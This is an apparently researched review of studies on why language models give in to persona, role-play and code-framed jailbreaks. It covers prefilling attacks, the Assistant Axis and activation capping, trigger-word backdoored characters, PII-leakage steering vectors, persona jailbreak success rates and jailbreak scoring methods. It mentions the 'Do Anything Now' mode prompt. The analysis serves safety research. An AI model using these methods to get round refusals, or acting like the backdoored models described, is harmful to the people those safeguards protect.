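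*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model on refusals but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that judges whether the content of the answer is safe. If the training prompts include enough requests for code, a method like this can penalise a harmful program directly. The argument from English refusals therefore applies less to such models, although no method can score outputs that never come up in training.

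### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusal training can also leave gaps when a model answers in ordinary prose. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the training mostly affects how a reply begins. Two small chat models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, opened about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

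A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\; \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Here $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest follows it with a probability of 0.9. The full answer almost never appears, but if anything else puts the first token in place, the rest will very likely follow.

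Qi and colleagues first tested this on the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which have no safety training, by starting each reply with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, making the models look nearly as safe as versions with safety training.

They then compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, on 330 harmful answers. At position $k$ they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as the predictions differ:

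$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The chat models diverged from models with no safety training much more over the first few tokens than later on, when both continued harmful text in nearly the same way. When the researchers started Llama's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

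Training data explains much of why models rarely refuse once a harmful answer has begun. People who write sample answers do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one. Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama further on a few hundred artificial examples that switch from a harmful beginning to a refusal. The success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model also became more resistant to other attacks.

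This adds to both explanations in *Jailbroken*. A request for a character's voice or for code gives the reply an opening other than a stock refusal. A program, for example, starts with an import or a function name rather than "I cannot". If refusals depend mostly on the opening words, either request could avoid a refusal without any subtle conflict of goals. Qi and colleagues did not test role-play or code, so this remains an inference.

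Later work suggests that the training is less shallow than the title implies. Kumar and colleagues measured how much their training reduced the probability of each token in harmful answers. Ordinary preference training still had an effect well into the reply, lowering the log probability of tokens 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3. If the logarithms are natural, a typical token became about 27 times less likely. Their modified method increased the average reduction to 9.0, so better training can make the effect deeper.

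A model may also continue a harmful answer even though its activations clearly mark the answer as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for this signal partway through harmful replies and found that it grew stronger as the reply went on, though the next word barely depended on it. The signal was hard to detect in the tokens of the reply itself but became clear when the researchers inserted the special marker that normally opens an assistant's turn.

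### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can check a claim of the character account inside open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each layer of such a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers average the activations over many replies of one kind and subtract the average for another kind. The result is a direction, a pattern that is stronger in the first kind of reply. Researchers can then measure how far a new reply lies along the direction. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

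Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, producing 1,200 replies per role, and used a judge model to remove replies that did not play the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for replies in the model's normal manner.

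They then looked for the main way in which the roles differ. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the normal assistant lay almost at the consultant end. The order of the roles was very similar between models (correlations above 0.92). Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

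the average activations for the normal assistant minus the average across the fully played roles.

Steering along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

The next test used 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone likely to help with a harmful request. They produced harmful answers far more often than the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and the models usually continued the conversation and offered something harmless. Steering the other way increased harmful answers a little.

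One conversation shows the movement along the axis. The user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its replies moved away from the assistant end as it began to give unethical advice. Questions about the broker's past moved them further. Then the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the replies drifted back. Qwen had answered every earlier harmful request, but after enough of these explanations it refused the next one in half of the researchers' reruns.

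Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the models, so distance accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, as the character account would predict.

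Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $\tau$ a chosen minimum, their "activation capping" replaces $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis $v$, which is scaled to length one. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the bracket equals −2, so the update adds $2v$ and raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. The best settings applied this update to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

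Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% and did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts effective. The researchers chose the capping settings using these same measures, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

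The axis appears to exist before post-training. When the researchers applied it to models that had only been pretrained, the text shifted towards supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants. Post-training may therefore build the assistant largely from helpful people in the pretraining text, which would fit the character account.

Coding does not seem to move models away from the assistant end of the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to that end during ordinary coding help but moved away from it during therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. If a harmful request for code has the same effect as an ordinary one, the assistant character is still in place when the model answers it, and the failure needs another explanation, such as the gap in training coverage.

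### Characters that training puts there

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) gives a model a bad character. They had GPT-5 answer everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a flattering or a fact-inventing assistant would. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each kind of answer.

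They then sent 100 malicious requests, phrased to suit the character. A response counted as a success only if it contained something usable, such as working code or step-by-step instructions.

| Model | Evil | Flattering | Fact-inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

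The evil models scored about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they had not become worse at everything. Training on plain incorrect advice produced almost no malice.

In another version, the bad character appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger word. With 500 triggered and 500 normal examples, the models still refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests when the trigger was absent. When it was present, malicious requests succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. A red team that didn't know the trigger word would probably have reported that the models were safe.

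Su and colleagues also looked inside the evil Qwen model, using a direction for evil behaviour from earlier research. Successful jailbreaks scored high along this direction, and direct requests that the model refused scored low. The comparison is weak because the two groups differ in wording as well as outcome. It is also weak because the measurement covers the reply itself, so a malicious reply may score high simply because it is malicious. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

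The experiment shows that a small amount of training can install a character that prompts later bring out. It doesn't show that an ordinary assistant already has such a character, and the original models' near-zero rates on these prompts give no sign of one. Lu and colleagues found that other persona prompts do work on unmodified models, but they did not require the answers to contain usable instructions.

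### Directions that raise leakage of personal data

Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, looked in February 2026 for a direction that makes a model more likely to write personal data (PII stands for personally identifiable information). Subtracting averages did not work well, because models produce such data too rarely to supply clear examples. The researchers instead had each model write 200,000 passages and marked every email address, phone number and name in them. They then searched for vectors $v$ that minimise

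$$-\sum_i l_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, v),$$

where $l_i$ is 1 if token $x_i$ belongs to a piece of personal data and 0 otherwise. The vectors make the marked tokens as likely as possible when added to the activations at the first token. Finding them requires the model's parameters but none of its training data.

The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, each on one of two email collections, so they could check every extracted item against the original messages. The table shows results for the larger collection, over 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. In "free sampling", the model writes without a prompt. "Tuned prompts" start it with tokens that earlier researchers had optimised for extraction.

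| Distinct real items extracted | Free sampling | With the direction | Tuned prompts | With the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, email addresses | 4,841 | 6,542 | 6,666 | 6,817 |
| Phi-2, phone numbers | 2,299 | 3,506 | 2,849 | 3,953 |
| Phi-2, names | 28,431 | 35,741 | 28,664 | 34,466 |
| Llama 3 8B, email addresses | 7,944 | 4,472 | 11,140 | 12,186 |
| Llama 3 8B, phone numbers | 3,330 | 1,709 | 4,078 | 4,766 |
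| Llama 3 8B, names | 27,227 | 33,857 | 38,411 | 51,810 |

The direction helped in 27 of 36 comparisons across all models and both collections, but its failures could be large. On the smaller collection, it cut the number of addresses extracted from Llama with tuned prompts from 3,840 to 273.

Subtracting the direction from GPT-Neo reduced leakage. With free sampling, the number of real names leaked from the Enron emails fell from 21,651 to 18,089. With tuned prompts on the same emails, the number of leaked phone numbers and email addresses fell to zero, but the quality of the text also collapsed, so this result is not much of an improvement.

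The direction seems to make the model produce more personal data in general, rather than recall memorized data about particular people. Marchyok and colleagues varied how many of the marked items were real and how many the model had made up. More real items did not consistently help, and the best result came with only 25% real. A model that writes more phone numbers will also produce more real ones. A direction specific to memorized data about a particular person would be more worrying and more useful to an auditor.

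None of these models was a chat assistant, and the experiment did not involve refusals. An assistant asked for a stranger's number can refuse because it does not know the number or because it should not share it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that these two kinds of refusal share a main direction in open-weight models, with further differences between them. A jailbreak that weakens the shared direction might therefore get an assistant to invent a number as well as to disclose one. That would fit the many made-up numbers in red-team results, but the study did not test it.

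### Correlation, steering and the largest models

Steering is better evidence of a cause than correlation, but it can still mislead. Adding a vector can make a model leak or misbehave even if ordinary prompts never work through that vector. This matters most for the personal data directions, because the researchers searched specifically for vectors that make personal data more likely. Finding some is therefore not very surprising, and the tuned prompts may work through a different mechanism.

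Persona jailbreaks move the model's activations along the Assistant Axis, and preventing this movement removes more than half of the harmful answers. Both findings are hard to explain unless the movement is part of how the jailbreaks work. The prompts that still succeed must work in some other way, or through parts of the assistant character that a single direction does not capture. Lu and colleagues doubt that one straight line can fully describe that character.

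The explanation for code has no comparable support, because *CodeAttack* and *Jailbroken* measured only what models wrote, and the 2026 studies of activations did not compare code answers with prose answers to the same harmful requests. The preference loss shows that a gap is possible, and the models' behaviour is consistent with one. A direct test would check whether the internal signal for a harmful request is weaker when the answer has to be code, or is equally strong but has less effect on the output.

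It is uncertain whether any of these findings hold for the largest closed models. The Assistant Axis is the most likely to, since it appeared in models from three companies and seems to come from pretraining, which all chat assistants share. Even so, the largest of those models had 70 billion parameters, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that is now common. There is less reason to expect the other results to hold. Su and colleagues studied models of at most 14 billion parameters that they had deliberately corrupted, and the personal data experiments used models of at most 8 billion. Fine-tuning a model on a single company's emails also makes those emails far more prominent than they would be among trillions of tokens of web text, so the extraction counts are a poor guide to how much a commercial assistant would reveal.

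These measurements require access to a model's activations, so only its developers can settle the question. *The Assistant Axis* has several authors at Anthropic, which could run the same test on Claude.

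## Controlled tests of role-play prompts

Anyone with access to a closed model can test how role-play prompts affect its replies, even though only the developer can look inside it. In the basic experiment, a tester sends the model the same request twice, once plainly and once with a character for it to play, and has the same judge score both replies. If only the role-play version succeeds, the character probably made the difference.

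When a model refuses a plain request but answers the role-play version, the role-play itself might not be the cause, because a role-play prompt is also longer, often takes several turns and may reword the request. A careful test therefore includes a harmless character with an equally long description. It also gives the plain request as many tries as the role-play version, since repetition alone can get past refusals.

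### Four kinds of pretence

People use "role-play" for at least four kinds of prompt, which strain different safeguards.

Some role-play prompts ask the assistant to speak as a malicious character, such as a smuggler or a propagandist. This makes it harder for the model to stay in its default assistant character, which developers trained to refuse.

In a fictional-scene prompt, the user asks for a story in which someone commits or explains a crime. The assistant has to distinguish describing a crime from teaching someone how to commit it. For example, a crime novelist may need a convincing poisoning, but not the dose and the supplier.

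In prompts that claim a profession, the user plays the role instead of the assistant. A nurse might have a good reason to ask about lethal doses, and developers often want people with good reasons to get help, but the assistant usually can't check the claim.

In some prompts, the best known being "Do Anything Now", the user tells the assistant that it is in a supposed unrestricted mode where its rules no longer apply. This tests whether the model follows the ranking of instructions, under which a user should not be able to cancel the developer's rules.

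Most of the experiments below concern malicious characters. The closest evidence on claimed professions comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who had a model rewrite each request using five persuasion techniques. Across three small models, their judge model counted 52.7% of cases as successes, while a trained classifier counted 6.7%. The test did not isolate false claims about the user, so it can't show how much pretending to be a nurse, for example, raises the success rate.

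### Insults and propaganda in 2023

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers used the system prompt to assign the model 90 characters to play, including dictators, athletes and business leaders, and mostly asked each one to say something bad about a country, a religion, a profession or some other subject. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating from five tries.

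| Character | Replied instead of declining | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 |
| A terrible person | 94% | 0.64 |

Having the model play "a normal person" nearly tripled its reply rate but hardly changed the toxicity of its replies. Playing any character seems to have weakened refusals somewhat, and playing a bad one also made the replies much more toxic. Toxicity for named people fell in between, averaging 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for business leaders.

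These requests invited abuse, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary user would have encountered. The invitation doesn't fully explain the effect, though, because toxicity still rose from 0.09 with no character to 0.42 for "a bad person" when the model only had to complete phrases taken from existing text. A toxicity scorer suits this experiment fairly well because the harm is the abusive language. It would work poorly for detecting instructions for a crime, which can be politely worded.

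Later that year, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the attack in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They had GPT-4 invent characters that would go along with a given kind of misuse and write the prompts that assigned those characters to a model. They tested one question for each of 43 kinds of harm. Each model answered each question 45 times with a character and 20 times without one.

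| Model | Harmful replies, no character | Harmful replies, with a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The paper describes the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase, but 0.23% is only about two replies out of 860, so that ratio is very unstable. The gap of 42 percentage points is more informative.

The baseline may also be low because some of the questions were mild, such as one about the roles of men and women in society. An ordinary assistant can answer that harmlessly without refusing, while a character with extreme views answers it with a sexist speech. The highest rates were for promoting xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that playing a character changes the opinions a model expresses, but weaker evidence that it leads the model to reveal dangerous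 knowledge. Shah and colleagues did get detailed instructions for serious crimes when a person edited the prompts and steered the conversation, but they present these as examples and give no success rate.

### Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues used better comparisons in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*. The latest version of their paper, from April 2026, reports tests with 40 forbidden questions, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. They asked the questions first without role-play, then to a character with only an ordinary name, then to one with only the name of a villain the model had invented earlier, and finally to a villain with a long biography. The table shows how many of the 40 questions two older models answered. The figures in brackets exclude answers that came with a warning or an ethical disclaimer.

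| Character | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| An ordinary name | 5 (0) | 14 (2) |
| One villain's name | 27 (17) | 27 (8) |
| Villains with full biographies | 38 (37) | 40 (38) |

Gemini gave 14 answers when the character had an ordinary name, although nearly all of them carried a warning. Without that comparison, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the character being a villain. Results also varied a lot between names. Another villain, whose name began with "Dr.", got only four answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo but 28 from Gemini. Collu and colleagues suggest that the title "Dr." made the character seem trustworthy.

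The experiment did not include a harmless character with a long biography. Each full villain was also tested only on the ten questions in its own speciality, whereas the bare names were tested on all 40. The added detail, the longer conversation and the match between character and question may therefore explain part of the result in the last row. Lu and colleagues found that a demon did more harm than an angel equally far from the normal assistant, which suggests that malice matters too.

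To test newer models, Collu and colleagues automated the conversations and ran each question 20 times. GPT-4.1-mini answered all 40 questions at least once, and GPT-4o-mini answered 39. GPT-4.1-mini's failures were not rare, even though one answer in 20 attempts was enough to count. It refused fewer than one attempt in ten overall, and 12 of 20 on the question it refused most often.

The missing question for GPT-4o-mini was never properly tested, so it does not count as a successful defence either. A second copy of the model was meant to write the attack prompts, but it refused every time on that question. The researchers discarded 113 of GPT-4o-mini's 800 runs because of such refusals. A real attacker would have seen those runs fail, at least until a retry, so leaving them out makes the attack look somewhat more reliable than it was.

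There is much less evidence on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model was tested on two questions, with 20 runs per question, and answered both. Gemini answered in 37 of its 40 runs and DeepSeek in 35. In DeepSeek's other five runs, the website displayed an answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests a filter outside the model.

The 40 runs show that the attack works reliably on those two questions, but they are little evidence about other questions, because each question was simply repeated 20 times. If the attack worked on a share $p$ of all similar questions, two chosen at random would both succeed with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.22$ that is about 5%, so two successes out of two are just about compatible with an attack that fails on most questions. If 40 different questions had all succeeded, $p$ would be about 0.93 or more by the same reasoning. The researchers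 did not choose their questions at random, so even these limits are optimistic. The results do show that both models had the weakness in 2025, but the sample is too small to rank them against GPT-4.1-mini or give a success rate for either.

Some of the results conflict with the 2023 work. Collu and colleagues could not reproduce Shah and colleagues' attack because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. They also found hate speech the hardest category, whereas xenophobia had been the easiest in 2023. The earlier study's mild questions could explain this, since a model has less to recognise when a question doesn't mention a minority. Prompts that used notorious real people as characters also failed, while those that used invented characters succeeded. Developers seem to have made models resist familiar role-play prompts, but unfamiliar ones still worked, at least on models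 released up to 2025.

### Searching for characters and changing them mid-conversation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used a program to search for more effective role-play characters. It started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films and repeatedly combined and altered them, keeping those that led to the fewest refusals. The researchers then tested the best descriptions on 520 requests from a collection called AdvBench and 1,200 from another called TrustLLM, none of which had been used in the search.

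| Model and requests | Refusals, plain | Refusals, with character | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, with character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

On AdvBench, refusals all but vanished and harmful answers hardly increased. The models stayed in character and changed the subject or gave a harmless reply. (Refusals and harmful answers can add up to more than 100% because different judges counted them, and some replies refuse first and then help anyway.)

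The search reduced refusals, which is what it had rewarded. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded harmful answers instead, the rate of harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini on TrustLLM rose to 45.1%, though refusals also became more common. The original characters were more dangerous when combined with other attacks. Persuasion alone got harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini on 48.1% of the AdvBench requests, and adding a character raised this to 68.1%. Weakening refusals evidently helps an attacker who has another way of getting the content.

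A character can also change in the course of a conversation. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a stable personality through the system prompt, then used only the user's messages to push them towards the opposite one. They measured the change with psychological questionnaires that score five traits, such as agreeableness, from 1 to 5. Their score is

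$$\text{STIR} = \frac{100}{4\,|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \max\big(0,\; d_i\,(P_i^{\text{after}} - P_i^{\text{before}})\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of targeted traits, $P_i$ is the score on trait $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the intended direction. The largest possible change is 4 points, so a fall in agreeableness from 5 to 2 scores 75.

On one questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 90 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 96. Random text of various kinds scored 0 and 1, so filling the conversation with words did not by itself produce high scores. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the shift grew with the number of turns. An adapted unrestricted-mode prompt scored 92 on DeepSeek-V3 and 0 on GPT-4o, which suggests that models can differ greatly in their resistance to the same kind of pretence.

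These scores measure personality and do not count harmful answers. The method also inserted questionnaire-style questions and answers into the conversation, so a model could score high by continuing the pattern. When the inserted answers concerned a related trait instead of the targeted one, the score fell to between 1 and 10. In simulated tutoring, customer support and mental health conversations, the most affected models reached only about 30. A tutoring model that becomes cold and careless would still be a problem for a school, even if it never produces forbidden content.

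*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) includes a test of Character.ai, which openly offers villainous characters such as bullies and "toxic" partners. The researchers chose two neutral companions, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, because an openly toxic character could have inflated the harm rate. This made the results easier to compare with those for Replika, another companion app, but left the effect of the villainous characters unmeasured. A test of those characters would need to separate cruelty that a user chose as entertainment from replies that encourage a distressed user to do something dangerous.

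### Answers that comply without helping

Judges often count a reply as a successful jailbreak just because the model didn't refuse, and the AdvBench results are an extreme case of this. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that contains cackling, swearing and a remark that the request is fun, followed only by fragments of the request's own wording. Two existing judges scored this reply as a complete jailbreak, although it contained no help.

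Their own method, StrongREJECT, has a model judge whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest rating on both scales.

To check StrongREJECT's scoring, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each reply from 0 to 1, and the median was used as the correct score. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average. StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high, and a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, did about as well.

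Souly and colleagues found that the judge prompt used by Shah and colleagues scored replies 0.23 too high. Shah and colleagues, however, compared their judge with their own labels for 300 replies and found that it missed about a third of the harmful ones, which would make their results too low. Both findings can be right, because Shah and colleagues asked whether a reply contained harmful content on the topic, while Souly and colleagues asked whether it would help someone carry out the request. A xenophobic rant meets the first criterion but may not meet the second. The 42% for GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often it produced offensive content, but probably too high as an estimate of how often it gave practical help.

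Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models less able to answer. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer without them, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. Few people can safely grade instructions for a weapon, but anyone can check a sum. The researchers therefore made models refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. If $U_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $U_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

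$$\text{tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}.$$

Suppose a model replies to 90 of 100 requests made with a role-play prompt. Of these replies, 72 are vague and rated 2 for both specificity and convincingness. The other 18 are correct and detailed, and are rated 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. The original model would have answered 80% of such requests correctly. The measures would then be as follows.

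| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies without a refusal | 90% |
| Average StrongREJECT score | 0.34 |
| Replies with a score above 0.5 | 18% |
| Jailbreak tax | 75% |

The vague replies score 0.25 each and the good ones 0.875, so the average is 0.34 with the ten refusals included. Accuracy among the 90 replies is 20%, so the tax is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. A headline of "90% success" would correctly report how often the model didn't refuse but would be badly misleading about how much its replies helped.

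Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, depended heavily on the attack. An automated method that keeps rewriting the prompt, often with role-play or a fictional scenario, reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions caused almost no loss. Attacks that succeeded more often did not reliably have a higher or lower tax.

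They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewriting maths problems to look like questions about bombs or drug trafficking. Two rewriting attacks got answers to more than 99% of the problems, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. This test is closer to a real jailbreak than one using a model that refuses algebra, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller than in the worst case. The rewriting attacks mix role-play with other tactics, so none of these figures measures the effect of role-play alone on accuracy.

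### Stronger models lose less

In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks they tested scored poorly. But an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models with safety training. A low average across many jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that a model will resist the most effective one for a particular request.

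Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, provide more direct evidence in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used role-play and other methods. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the stronger models after it lost less than 10% under the role-play attacks and most others without ciphers.

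A role-play prompt may reduce performance only slightly because the model can read the question without decoding anything. Performance still fell more on questions that required more reasoning, with an average loss across all models of 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals.

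Nikolić and colleagues had found no benefit from size when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results. Nikolić and colleagues included methods that rewrite the prompt for each question and can muddle the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact or encode it. They also tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set, as a determined attacker might.

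These results concern what a model can still do under a jailbreak, and a small loss in capability does not mean that the jailbreak gets past current refusals. But researchers can no longer safely assume that a jailbreak will leave a strong model too confused to help. Those who count compliance should still check the answers, without assuming that most will be useless.

### Dark stories and harmful answers

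Tests can also judge fiction by how useful it is, using requests with specific, checkable answers to separate dark stories from harmful answers. Souly and colleagues wrote or selected 313 requests for which a person with internet access could find a good answer within an hour. A menacing scene that lacks the requested information should score close to zero.

This rule works less well for hate speech and propaganda. A racist speech can do harm without accurate facts, and a novel about racism may need to include one. The judge has to consider whether the text attacks a real group, whether the story treats the speech as a character's view, and whether someone could publish the passage unchanged on its own. People will disagree about such cases, so researchers should state their rule and report how often their raters agreed.

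Automated judges have particular trouble with fiction. Nguyen and colleagues' judge model and trained classifier disagreed about the nested science-fiction stories, and a search for refusal phrases gave a higher success rate than either, at 66%. No person had labelled the replies independently, so it is unclear which of the three methods was most accurate. The stories' style may have influenced the judges. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers before and after an angry rewrite that was meant to keep the same information. The ratings fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points out of 10. These models were not judging harm, but a villain's voice could easily sway a judge of harm in the same way.

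The number of tries mattered here too. On Vicuna, one of the models, the science-fiction attack had a success rate of 32% with one reply per request and 66% with five, as scored by the judge model.

A test that contains only dangerous requests can't detect whether a model refuses or spoils legitimate stories. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models play fictional villains. They asked models to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had a model deduct points whenever a reply did not fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains.

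Scores drop most between the flawed and the selfish characters, so models struggle well before a character is outright evil. They often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression, which made the villain less convincing without making the story safer. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and some heavily safety-trained models were especially poor at playing villains, which fits that view. However, they did not compare the same model before and after such training, and deceitful characters may simply be harder to write. Their scores also measure only how faithfully a model plays the character, so they can't show how often an assistant refuses a novelist's request.

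## Controlled tests of answers given in code

In December 2022 Steven Piantadosi, a computational cognitive scientist at Berkeley, asked the newly launched ChatGPT for a Python function that used race and gender to judge whether someone would make a good scientist. ChatGPT wrote one that approved only white men. According to The Story Exchange, his posts about it went viral on Twitter, and he took the reply as a sign of "a more fundamental problem" with the structure of such models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised him to report the reply by giving it a thumbs down.

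### Two readings of one function

On Piantadosi's reading, the model had learned a prejudice that its safeguards normally hid, and an unusual kind of request brought it out. But his question named race and gender as the inputs, so any function that used them had to favour somebody, and the model may have filled in the most familiar stereotype. On both readings the model had learned the stereotype, but they differ over whether it would have used it if the question had not mentioned race and gender.

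A single exchange can't settle this, but some control prompts could help:

- The same question in prose. If the assistant rejects the idea in prose but writes the function anyway, the request for code got past something. If it expresses the prejudice both times, its refusals were hiding nothing.
- The same request with meaningless inputs, such as birth month and shoe size. A model that invents a rule for these too will complete almost any premise.
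- The original request, plus permission to ignore any input that doesn't matter.
- A request that lists race and gender among many other facts, such as degrees and publications, and leaves the choice to the model. If the function still uses gender, the question didn't force it to.

AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* provides some evidence on the first control. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were strongly biased on an established prose test, in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one exchange, ChatGPT wrote that attorneys cannot be pregnant. Such questions would not trigger a refusal, so at least some of the bias was already visible in prose answers.

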